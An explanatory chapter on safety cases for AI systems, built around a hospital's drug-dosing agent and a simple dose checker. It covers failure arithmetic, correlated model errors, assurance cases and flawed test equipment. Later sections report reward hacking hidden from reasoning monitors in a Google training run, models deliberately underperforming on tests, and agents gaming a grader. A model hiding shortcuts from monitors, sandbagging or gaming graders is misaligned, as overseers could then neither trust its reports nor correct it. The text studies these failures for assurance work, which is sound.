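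### A complex component under a simple checker

The split between model and checker follows an older design, in which a simple component that engineers can verify supervises a complex one that they cannot. Lui Sha described a well-known version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the proven control laws of the Boeing 747. The main controller performs better, and the aircraft can fall back on the second.

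TR 5469 recommends similar arrangements for AI. As Flehmig and colleagues summarise them, a conventional backup can take over when a detector finds a problem, a supervisor can keep the AI's actions within fixed limits, or several models can vote. The first two can rely on components that a team can verify, while voting depends on the models making different mistakes.

The supervisor needs a safe state that it can force the system into. For a factory robot, that is usually standing still. For a drug dose, leaving the current dose unchanged can be dangerous. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail, yesterday's dose may become an overdose, and a checker that only rejects the model's miscalculated reduction leaves the patient on it. So when the checker rejects a change, it should also alert a pharmacist, set a deadline for a decision, and pass the case to a doctor if nobody responds in time.

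The limits should be simple enough to verify and tight enough to catch most harmful actions. The hospital could add a rule that the agent may not raise a dose by more than 20 per cent in a day. The check takes one line of arithmetic and would catch a switch from micrograms to milligrams even if the drug database had the wrong maximum. It would also slow down many other errors, giving staff more time to notice them.

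Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that visits patients' rooms. Before the robot moves, one layer can check its plan against rules such as not entering during rest hours. A second layer can detect that a room is closed for a procedure, but only once the robot has current information about the building. A third has to control speed and distance while the robot is moving.

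The argument is convincing for robots. An agent that only edits records may not need the third layer, but it still needs checks at different times, because a dose that was safe when the model planned it may be unsafe by the time a nurse gives it.

The failure rates of two components can be multiplied together only if both guard against the same danger and fail independently. Layers like these each guard against a different danger, so if each of the three works 99 per cent of the time, Bensalem and colleagues' method guarantees only that all three work at least 97 per cent of the time.

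### What common causes do to the arithmetic

Suppose the model proposes a dangerous dose in 1 case in 100. The team tests the checker on dangerous doses that pharmacists made up, and it misses 1 in 100 of them. The checker's code can meet level D and still have this miss rate, because some harmful doses are below the limit that the code correctly enforces.

If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose gets through in 1/100 × 1/100 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each component's failures have a common cause, such as a wrong weight in the record. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If q is the failure rate of each component, the combined rate is:

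βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The common causes contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and contribute 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Dangerous doses that get through | Average interval at 300 changes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 33 days |
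| 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 | 17 days |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 925 | 3 days |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 199 | 16 hours |

Even the best of these figures would be unacceptable for a fatal overdose, so a real hospital would need a better model, a better checker or a pharmacist's approval. The table is more useful for deciding what to improve. With a 10 per cent share of common causes, making the checker ten times better at catching independent errors improves the result only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 992. Halving that share instead improves it to about 1 in 1,700.

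The calculation also implies that the checker misses about 11 per cent of the model's real errors, although it missed only 1 per cent of the made-up ones. The hospital should therefore collect dangerous doses that the model has actually proposed and run the checker on those. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100, the hospital needs about 300 such doses with no misses. A model that errs once in 100 cases has to handle 30,000 cases to produce that many dangerous doses, the same number of cases that the rule of three requires for testing the whole system. Dividing the system into two parts doesn't reduce the testing unless the team can support the claim of independence in some other way.

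The most practical way to make it less likely that both components fail together is to remove inputs they share. The checker could use a second drug database from another publisher. It would still need the patient's weight, though, and a nurse's typing error would mislead both components. The checker could therefore withhold approval of a change if the weight differs from the previous one by more than 10 per cent.

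### Evidence from independent programs and models

Engineers once hoped that separate teams working from the same specification would make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 versions of one program, which they ran on a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli report, the versions failed on average seven times in 10,000 inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers later got similar results. There was some dispute about the credibility of these experiments, and they could only test programs unreliable enough to fail together during testing.

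Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail together even if their developers never share a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and two models each get a tenth of the hard cases wrong and all the others right. Each model is then wrong in 1 case in 100. Even if their errors on the hard cases are independent, both are wrong in 1 case in 1,000, which is ten times the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying their overall error rates.

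A long period without joint failures doesn't prove that components fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three program versions vote, each fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

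Language models have even more in common than those programs did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

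This is a serious problem for any design that compares two models' answers, because the comparison can't detect an error when both give the same wrong answer. The study used test questions and a task of screening job applications, so its figures don't carry over to drug doses, and developers have since released much stronger models. A hospital would have to measure how often its models make the same errors on its own cases. But the result shows that we can't assume two models err independently just because they have different names.

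*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different versions of software is somewhat more reliable than using a single version. A team can expect some benefit from a second model, but it cannot calculate that benefit by multiplying error rates.

### When a second model helps

A fixed rule is better than a second model when the team can state the danger exactly and has reliable data to check it against. Engineers can test a rule at its boundaries and sometimes prove it correct, and a persuasive letter cannot create an exception to it. A second model is useful when the danger depends on the meaning of a text and nobody can write a rule for it.

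| Danger in the dosing agent | Better check | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single dose above the maximum | Fixed rule | The limit is a number |
| The same drug as a tablet and an infusion | Fixed rule | Code can add up the doses in the record |
| A letter about another patient with the same name | Fixed rule, then a second model | Code can compare dates of birth, but if the letter gives none, someone has to judge from its content |
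| A note that the patient bled badly on this drug years ago | Second model | Doctors can describe this in countless ways |

A second model gives more protection if it does a different job from the first. If it sees the first model's reasoning and is asked "Is this correct?", it may follow the same argument to the same mistake. The hospital could instead give it only the patient's notes, not the proposed dose, and ask for any reason to avoid the drug. The second model should also come from another developer, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this helps less with the most capable models.

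The second model should be able to stop a change or send it to a pharmacist, but never to approve one that a fixed rule has rejected. Its mistakes then waste time instead of removing a protection, but the wasted time still matters. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 300 daily changes, pharmacists get six unnecessary cases a day and can examine each one properly. At 20 per cent they get 60, which is too many to review carefully.

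## Writing a safety case that exposes a weak component

The hospital's dosing agent now combines a language model at QM with a checker at level D, and the team has to explain in the safety case why that is acceptable. They should also show what each claim depends on, so that anyone who later finds a component is weaker than the team thought can see which claims no longer hold.

### Goal Structuring Notation

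Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram is a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example from the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The checker rejects every dose above the limit |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the smaller claims add up to the larger one | Follow a dose from the patient's data to the record |
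| Solution | Circle | A piece of evidence | The report on the checker's tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting in which a claim applies | Adults on the general wards |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Something the argument takes as true | Nurses weigh every patient |

Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows point to context and assumptions. A small diamond marks a claim that the team has not yet supported. Gaps are easier to see in a diagram than in a 200-page document, but the notation doesn't show whether the evidence is good.

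### A case for the dosing agent

The top claim is that the agent is acceptably unlikely to cause an overdose on the general wards. The context gives the exact versions of the model, scaffold and system prompt. The strategy traces a dose from the facts it is based on to the medication record, and depends on all ten claims below.

| | Claim | Component | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The weight on record is right and recent | Nurses' entries | Staff reweigh a random sample of patients |
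| 2 | The model and the checker get the right patient's data | Scaffold | Tests with patients who share a name |
| 3 | The limit for each drug is right | Drug database | Comparison with another publisher's limits |
| 4 | The checker rejects every dose above the limit | Dose-limit checker | A machine-checked proof |
| 5 | The record accepts only doses that the checker has approved | Record-writing interface | Attempts to write without approval |
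| 6 | A rejected change reaches a pharmacist in time | Alert service | Timed drills |
| 7 | The model proposes a harmful dose below the limit in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases | Model | 30,000 past cases without a harmful proposal, replayed in the test environment |
| 8 | The test environment reports a harmful dose when there is one | Test environment | Pharmacists plant harmful doses and count how many it reports |
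| 9 | No lower-level component can alter the others | Accounts and network controls | Attempts from every lower-level account |
| 10 | The wards run the software that the team tested | Package mirror | Checksums that the mirror supplies |

A first draft would probably leave out claims 8 and 10, because neither the test environment nor the package mirror handles a patient's dose. Without claim 8, the 30,000 clean cases would appear to support claim 7 directly, and readers would have no reason to ask about the test environment.

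Suppose a reviewer finds that the test environment, which the team listed at level D, has had only ordinary quality control. Claim 8 is no longer supported, because the trial with planted doses was never done to the required standard. Claim 7 also loses its support, since its evidence came from the same environment, and so does the top claim, because it needs all ten. Claim 4 is still supported because its proof did not use the test environment.

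| Component lowered to QM | Claims that fall directly | Claims that lose their evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test environment | 8 | 7 |
| Package mirror | 9 and 10 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Dashboard that counts changes | None | None |

Lowering the package mirror's assurance level does far more damage to the safety case. The mirror can put altered code into every component except the weights and the drug limits, so the tests and even the proof may apply to software that the wards are not running. The hospital could fix most of this by taking the checksums from a record that the mirror cannot change, but the checksum comparison would then need level D.

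### Modules and contracts

The hospital cannot write the whole case itself, because it does not know how the publisher compiles the drug database. GSN lets them split the case into modules. The publisher argues for its database in one module, and the hospital's module refers to the conclusion. A contract between the modules specifies which claim in one supports which claim in the other, and under what conditions.

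| | Contract for the drug database |
| --- | --- |
| The publisher's module claims | Limits for adults match the national formulary, with changes added within 24 hours |
| The hospital's module must ensure | The agent queries the current edition, uses it only for adults, and sends weights in kilograms |
| The evidence must meet | Level D |
| The publisher must give notice of | Any change to the units, the sources or the update time |

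If the publisher replaces its servers and its claim still holds, the hospital does not need to reopen its own case. If updates start to take a week, the contract fails and so does claim 3. The hospital should write "level D" into the contract, because a correctly worded claim can still have only ordinary evidence behind it.

Modules can be nested. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point out that a model with its safeguards can itself become a component of a larger system. But the people who write each module see only their own part. If the publisher and the alert service both depend on the same cloud account, each module can be sound while one expired password disables both components. Someone has to check the modules' assumptions for such overlaps.

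### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose the team has 1 per cent doubt about each of the ten claims, meaning that it sees a 1 per cent chance that the claim is false. If the claims together are enough to establish the top claim, the case can be wrong only if at least one of them is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

total doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀ = 10 × 1% = 10%

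If the reviewer's discovery raises the doubt about claim 8 to 20 per cent, the bound becomes 9 × 1% + 20% = 29%. For simplicity, this calculation leaves the doubt about claim 7 unchanged, though it should rise too.

| | All ten claims at 1% doubt | One claim at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest possible total, if the doubts overlap completely | 1% | 20% |
| Total if the claims are independent | 9.6% | 26.9% |
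| Highest possible total | 10% | 29% |

The total doubt can't fall below the largest single doubt. The team could perfect the other nine claims and still have 20 per cent doubt about the whole case, so its next month of work should go into the test environment.

The sum also shows why it is hard to be highly confident in a large case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), studied a fragment of a case about cyberattacks that had only seven parts. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, the researchers needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. They thought this would be very hard to achieve for claims about uncertain future events.

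### What a figure for doubt means

A doubt of 29 per cent doesn't mean that 29 per cent of doses are harmful. It expresses how unsure people are that the argument is right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, connect the two kinds of number with a simple formula:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the case is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

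Suppose the agent causes one harmful overdose in 100,000 changes if the case is right, and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the case is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,200 per change. If the chance is 29 per cent, the risk is about 1 in 3,400. In both calculations, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the case is wrong, so making the agent safer in the circumstances the case already covers would hardly reduce the overall risk.

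The inputs to a confidence calculation are people's judgements, and nobody can reliably tell 1 per cent doubt from half a per cent. The result also depends heavily on the formula. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three claims have confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent. Adding the doubts gives at least 55 per cent confidence in the conclusion, averaging gives 85 per cent, and multiplying the doubts gives 99.7 per cent. Multiplication suits separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, but only if their weaknesses are independent. Shared inputs can easily undermine that independence, as with the dosing agent's model and checker.

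Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method, because the calculated confidence falls as an argument grows and the method doesn't account for why the claims support the conclusion. They still consider it useful for finding claims that need more work, which is its purpose here. Averaging is poor at this, giving 97.1 per cent confidence in the ten-claim case even though one claim is weak.

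Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, researchers at NASA, objected to several published methods because many strong claims could hide a very weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that, in their method, people judge whether each claim is true before calculating anything, so an obviously weak claim stops the case. That is a good answer when people know about the weakness. They usually don't when a component is misclassified, so it is worth calculating the sum of doubts alongside the team's preferred method.

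### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, and most of it uses no probabilities. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the aim as an argument so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. Two of the method's rules help expose weak components.

One rule splits evidence into a measured claim, such as "The agent handled 30,000 cases with no reported harm", and a useful claim, such as "The model rarely proposes harmful doses". The team has to justify the step from the first to the second, and the justification has to mention the test environment. The other rule is that each step in the argument can carry a side-claim stating what must be true for the step to work. If the argument deals with hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard,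 alone and in combination. In the hospital, checking that side-claim would prompt someone to ask about a patient who gets the same painkiller as a tablet and an infusion.

People record a doubt by attaching it to the claim it could undermine. A doubt stated precisely becomes a defeater, and the argument does not count as sound until the team has dealt with it.

| Status of the defeater | Meaning | Example |
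| --- | --- | --- |
| Sustained | The doubt is justified, so the case or the system must change | The 30,000 cases include nobody on dialysis |
| Addressed | The team has made the change and keeps the doubt as a record | The team adds dialysis patients and repeats the tests |
| Refuted | Evidence shows that the doubt is wrong | Someone suspects that the checker rounds doses down, and the proof rules it out |
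| Residual | The doubt remains, and someone has shown that its risk is negligible | A drill may not match the busiest night of the year |

Teams can misuse the last category. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor doubts add up, so ten may be acceptable where a hundred are not. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, the fraction of defeaters the team has resolved. If a team has resolved eight out of ten, the other two could be trivial or fatal, and the team can improve its score by listing easy doubts.

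Keeping old doubts in the safety case helps the next team. *Assurance 2.0*, the method's 2020 manifesto, notes that engineers have always questioned and corrected their arguments but often leave no record, and it makes that record part of the case. If the hospital replaces the model two years later, the new team can use the dialysis defeater to decide what to test.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

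According to the review, BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. At the 2004 meeting where the customer was to accept the case, the company's representatives gave the impression that the work was complete and did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, later indicated it was satisfied without having read the reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years.

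The case therefore contained a warning about its own weakness, but nobody took it into account in the decision. An unclassified hazard is particularly damaging because a team can't use it to set an assurance level for any component. If the hospital had left "the agent enters a change in the wrong patient's record" unclassified, the team couldn't have told whether the scaffold had enough evidence behind it.

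The first page of the safety case should give the number of open and unclassified hazards, the date of the oldest, and who is responsible for them. An unclassified hazard should count as level D until someone classifies it. The person who approves the agent should have to accept each open hazard by name, because hazards are too easy to miss when one signature covers the whole document.

### Components that produce the evidence

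A test can go wrong because of the equipment that runs it or the rule used to mark it. Engineers call whatever decides the right answer a test oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby use invented figures to show how a poor oracle affects test results. In their example, a correct system passes 98.5 per cent of the time and a faulty one passes 33 per cent of the time, so a correct system is only about three times as likely to pass. If the team improves the oracle by first making sure that the specification is clear enough to test, a faulty system passes only 13 per cent of the time. A correct system is then about seven and a half times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so a pass is stronger evidence that the system is correct, even though the software under test has not changed.

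SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to mark solutions correctly. In 2024, OpenAI released this benchmark of 500 programming problems from real projects. Experienced developers had screened the problems, and automatic tests decide whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required the code to be written in a particular way, and others checked for features that the problem did not mention.

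That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. The rest of the benchmark probably has fewer faults, because OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, and stopped recommending the benchmark.

Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, remembered answers make it look stronger, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. The same benchmark can therefore need different checks depending on the claim it supports. A company that advertises its model's skill should check mainly for remembered answers, while one that argues its model is too weak to be dangerous should check mainly for faulty tests.

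Graders can also score ability too high. Lu and Bengio recount that, in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents found a way to calculate the answers without hacking anything, and the grader checked only the answer.

### Capability cases for AI models

Some AI safety cases rest on the claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published an early template for this kind of argument in November 2024. A developer using it identifies ways someone might use a model in a cyberattack, turns these into test tasks, specifies how to run the tests and uses the results to argue that the model can't help much. According to Barrett and colleagues, the template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim rests on two smaller ones: the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks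 in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Developers can no longer make this argument for their strongest models, some of which have broken into real companies' systems during tests. The structure is still useful for smaller models and other abilities. Its weakness is that almost anything that makes the model fail a test, including a fault in the test equipment, supports the claim that the model is safe. In most safety cases, such a fault may help or harm the argument.

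Suppose a developer gives a model 40 hacking tasks, and it solves three. The developer concludes that the model is too weak to be dangerous. An engineer notices that the scaffold cuts off every tool's output after 2,000 characters, so the model has been reading only the top of each file. After a one-line fix, it solves 22. Nobody had thought of the truncation rule as safety-related, but it was the main reason the model looked safe. The scaffold needs the same level of assurance as the claim it supports, even if it is never used outside the laboratory.

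A team can look for such faults before relying on a low score:

- Have a skilled person solve several tasks through the same scaffold, with only the tools and output that the model gets.
- Run an older model whose score on similar tasks is already known.
- Read a sample of failed attempts, and count how many ended in a tool error, a time limit or a refusal.
- Try a second scaffold, preferably one built by another organisation, and report the higher score.

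Later cases pay more attention to these problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions and included reviews by an internal team and METR. The company said the report was "not currently load-bearing" under its policy because the model had not crossed the relevant threshold, which made the report a good opportunity to practise.

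Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can) separately from models that recognise a test and deliberately underperform. It also has a section on the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out than a broken scaffold, because fixing the test setup will not reveal it. A developer who finds signs of deliberate underperformance should treat the low score as missing evidence.

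### Google's misplaced penalty

A developer can also weaken its safety evidence during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task) to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, but it also discouraged the model from writing about it.

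Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's report.

| Measure | Change during the training run |
| --- | --- |
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it took silently rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who watched only the first measure would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

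Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

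The penalty weakened the evidence that comes from reading a model's reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others. It would catch about 89 per cent of shortcuts at the start of the run and 64 per cent at the end, with no change to the monitor. A clean record would therefore be weaker evidence that the model took no shortcuts. The same training would also weaken tests that judge honesty from the reasoning and investigations that use it to establish what an agent intended.

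If a safety case claims that "the monitor will notice when the agent cheats", the code that scored the model during training needs the same assurance level as that claim, because it can make the claim false. Most developers would classify this code as ordinary research software. The case should state separately that training did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning. The evidence could be a record of what each scoring program could see, along with a trial that counts, before and after training, how often the model takes shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning. A hospital that rents a model and relies on such a monitor should ask the provider for the record and the trial results.

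### Changes that reopen the case

A safety case describes a system at one moment, so the team needs to decide in advance which changes will reopen it. For the dosing agent, the list might look like this.

| Change | What to check again |
| --- | --- |
| New model version, or a different reasoning budget | Claim 7, with the full set of cases |
| Edit to the scaffold or system prompt | Claims 2 and 7 |
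| New tool, permission or credential | The level of every component that can use it, then claim 9 |
| New test cases, or a new way of marking them | Claim 8, then claim 7 |
| New kind of patient | The context, the hazards and then every claim |
| New edition of the drug database | The contract, and claim 3 if its conditions have changed |
| Incident, near miss or published flaw | Every claim that relies on the affected component |
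| No change for a year | The assumptions, and any evidence that depends on how people behave |

The last row is easy to forget. Nurses may stop weighing patients during a staff shortage without anyone editing a line of code.

Koch suggests rules for handling evidence. The team should record the exact version each result applies to and what would make the result out of date, such as a new tool or a change in requirements. If the team doesn't know everything a component depends on, it should repeat more of the tests, because a dependency it doesn't know about may have changed. It should set the pass mark before testing begins. A failed test should block a claim even if other tests of the same claim passed, since otherwise people can keep testing until they get a good result.

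The team also needs a way to withdraw the agent when the case fails. Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that a developer could take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and switch the function off a day later. Their confidence in these steps was 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the overall confidence is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22 per cent. The hospital could do better by suspending the agent first and revising the case afterwards, if the wards can adjust doses by hand.

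### Promoting a prototype and lowering a level

Prototypes usually enter safety cases by accident, when somebody needs a result and the prototype already works. The simplest protection is a rule that no prototype may supply evidence for a claim until someone promotes it. The release system can enforce this by rejecting test results from any component without a recorded assurance level.

Promotion should follow a fixed order:

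1. Write down the new job, and trace the level that it requires.
2. Freeze one version and remove the prototype's passwords, sample data and debugging features.
3. Compare the existing evidence with what the level demands, and list every gap.
4. Do the missing work, rebuild the component or separate it from anything that needs a higher level.
5. Have someone who did not build it approve the result.
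6. Repeat any earlier test whose result the team still wants to use.

Teams will be tempted to skip the last step, which is to repeat the tests they ran before promotion. Those tests used equipment that nobody had checked, and fixing the equipment does not correct the old results. Repeating the tests takes a little computing time, and if the new results disagree with the old ones, the team has found a false claim before it affects a patient.

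Anyone should be able to raise a component's level immediately, because the worst outcome is some unnecessary work. Lowering a level needs more control, so the component's owner and the manager with the release deadline should be able to propose a reduction but not approve it. At the hospital, the head of clinical safety could approve it with the written agreement of an independent reviewer. The request has to show that the component can no longer contribute to the hazard in the way that justified its old level, for example because the hospital has removed its access to the record. "It has never failed" and "the work would take too long" are not reasons to lower a level.

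Sometimes a team has to run a component below its required level temporarily, for instance during an urgent repair. The team should record this as an exception and leave the required level unchanged. The exception should cover one version and one use, name the extra safeguard that applies in the meantime, and expire on a set date. If it expires before the work is finished, the agent stops or the people who approved the exception have to decide again.

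### What an independent reviewer should ask for

Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning outsiders to find flaws in the argument, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. An outsider with a week will learn little from reading the case from beginning to end, and is more likely to find a weak component by making specific requests.

| Ask for | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
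| Every open hazard, unresolved doubt and current exception | Problems that the summary leaves out |
| Every component that produced or marked evidence, with its level | Unchecked test environments, graders and scaffolds |
| Failed, cancelled and repeated tests | Selective reporting |
| The pass mark for each test, and the date when the team set it | A standard chosen to fit the result |
| Every level that anyone has lowered, with the reason | Pressure from cost or deadlines |
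| The versions now running, compared with those in the evidence | Tests of software that is no longer in use |
| A live trial with a fault that the reviewer chooses | Safeguards that work only on paper |

For the live trial, the reviewer might secretly change one drug limit in the hospital's test copy of the database and see whether the comparison with the other publisher detects it. The reviewer could also pick any component marked QM and ask the team to show, within an hour, what stops it from changing a dose. If the team needs longer, claim 9 probably has less evidence behind it than it appears to have in the case.

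The hospital should let the reviewer report directly to the person who approves the agent, and it should attach the unedited review to the safety case. It should also pay for the review whatever the outcome and give the reviewer enough time to read the underlying reports.
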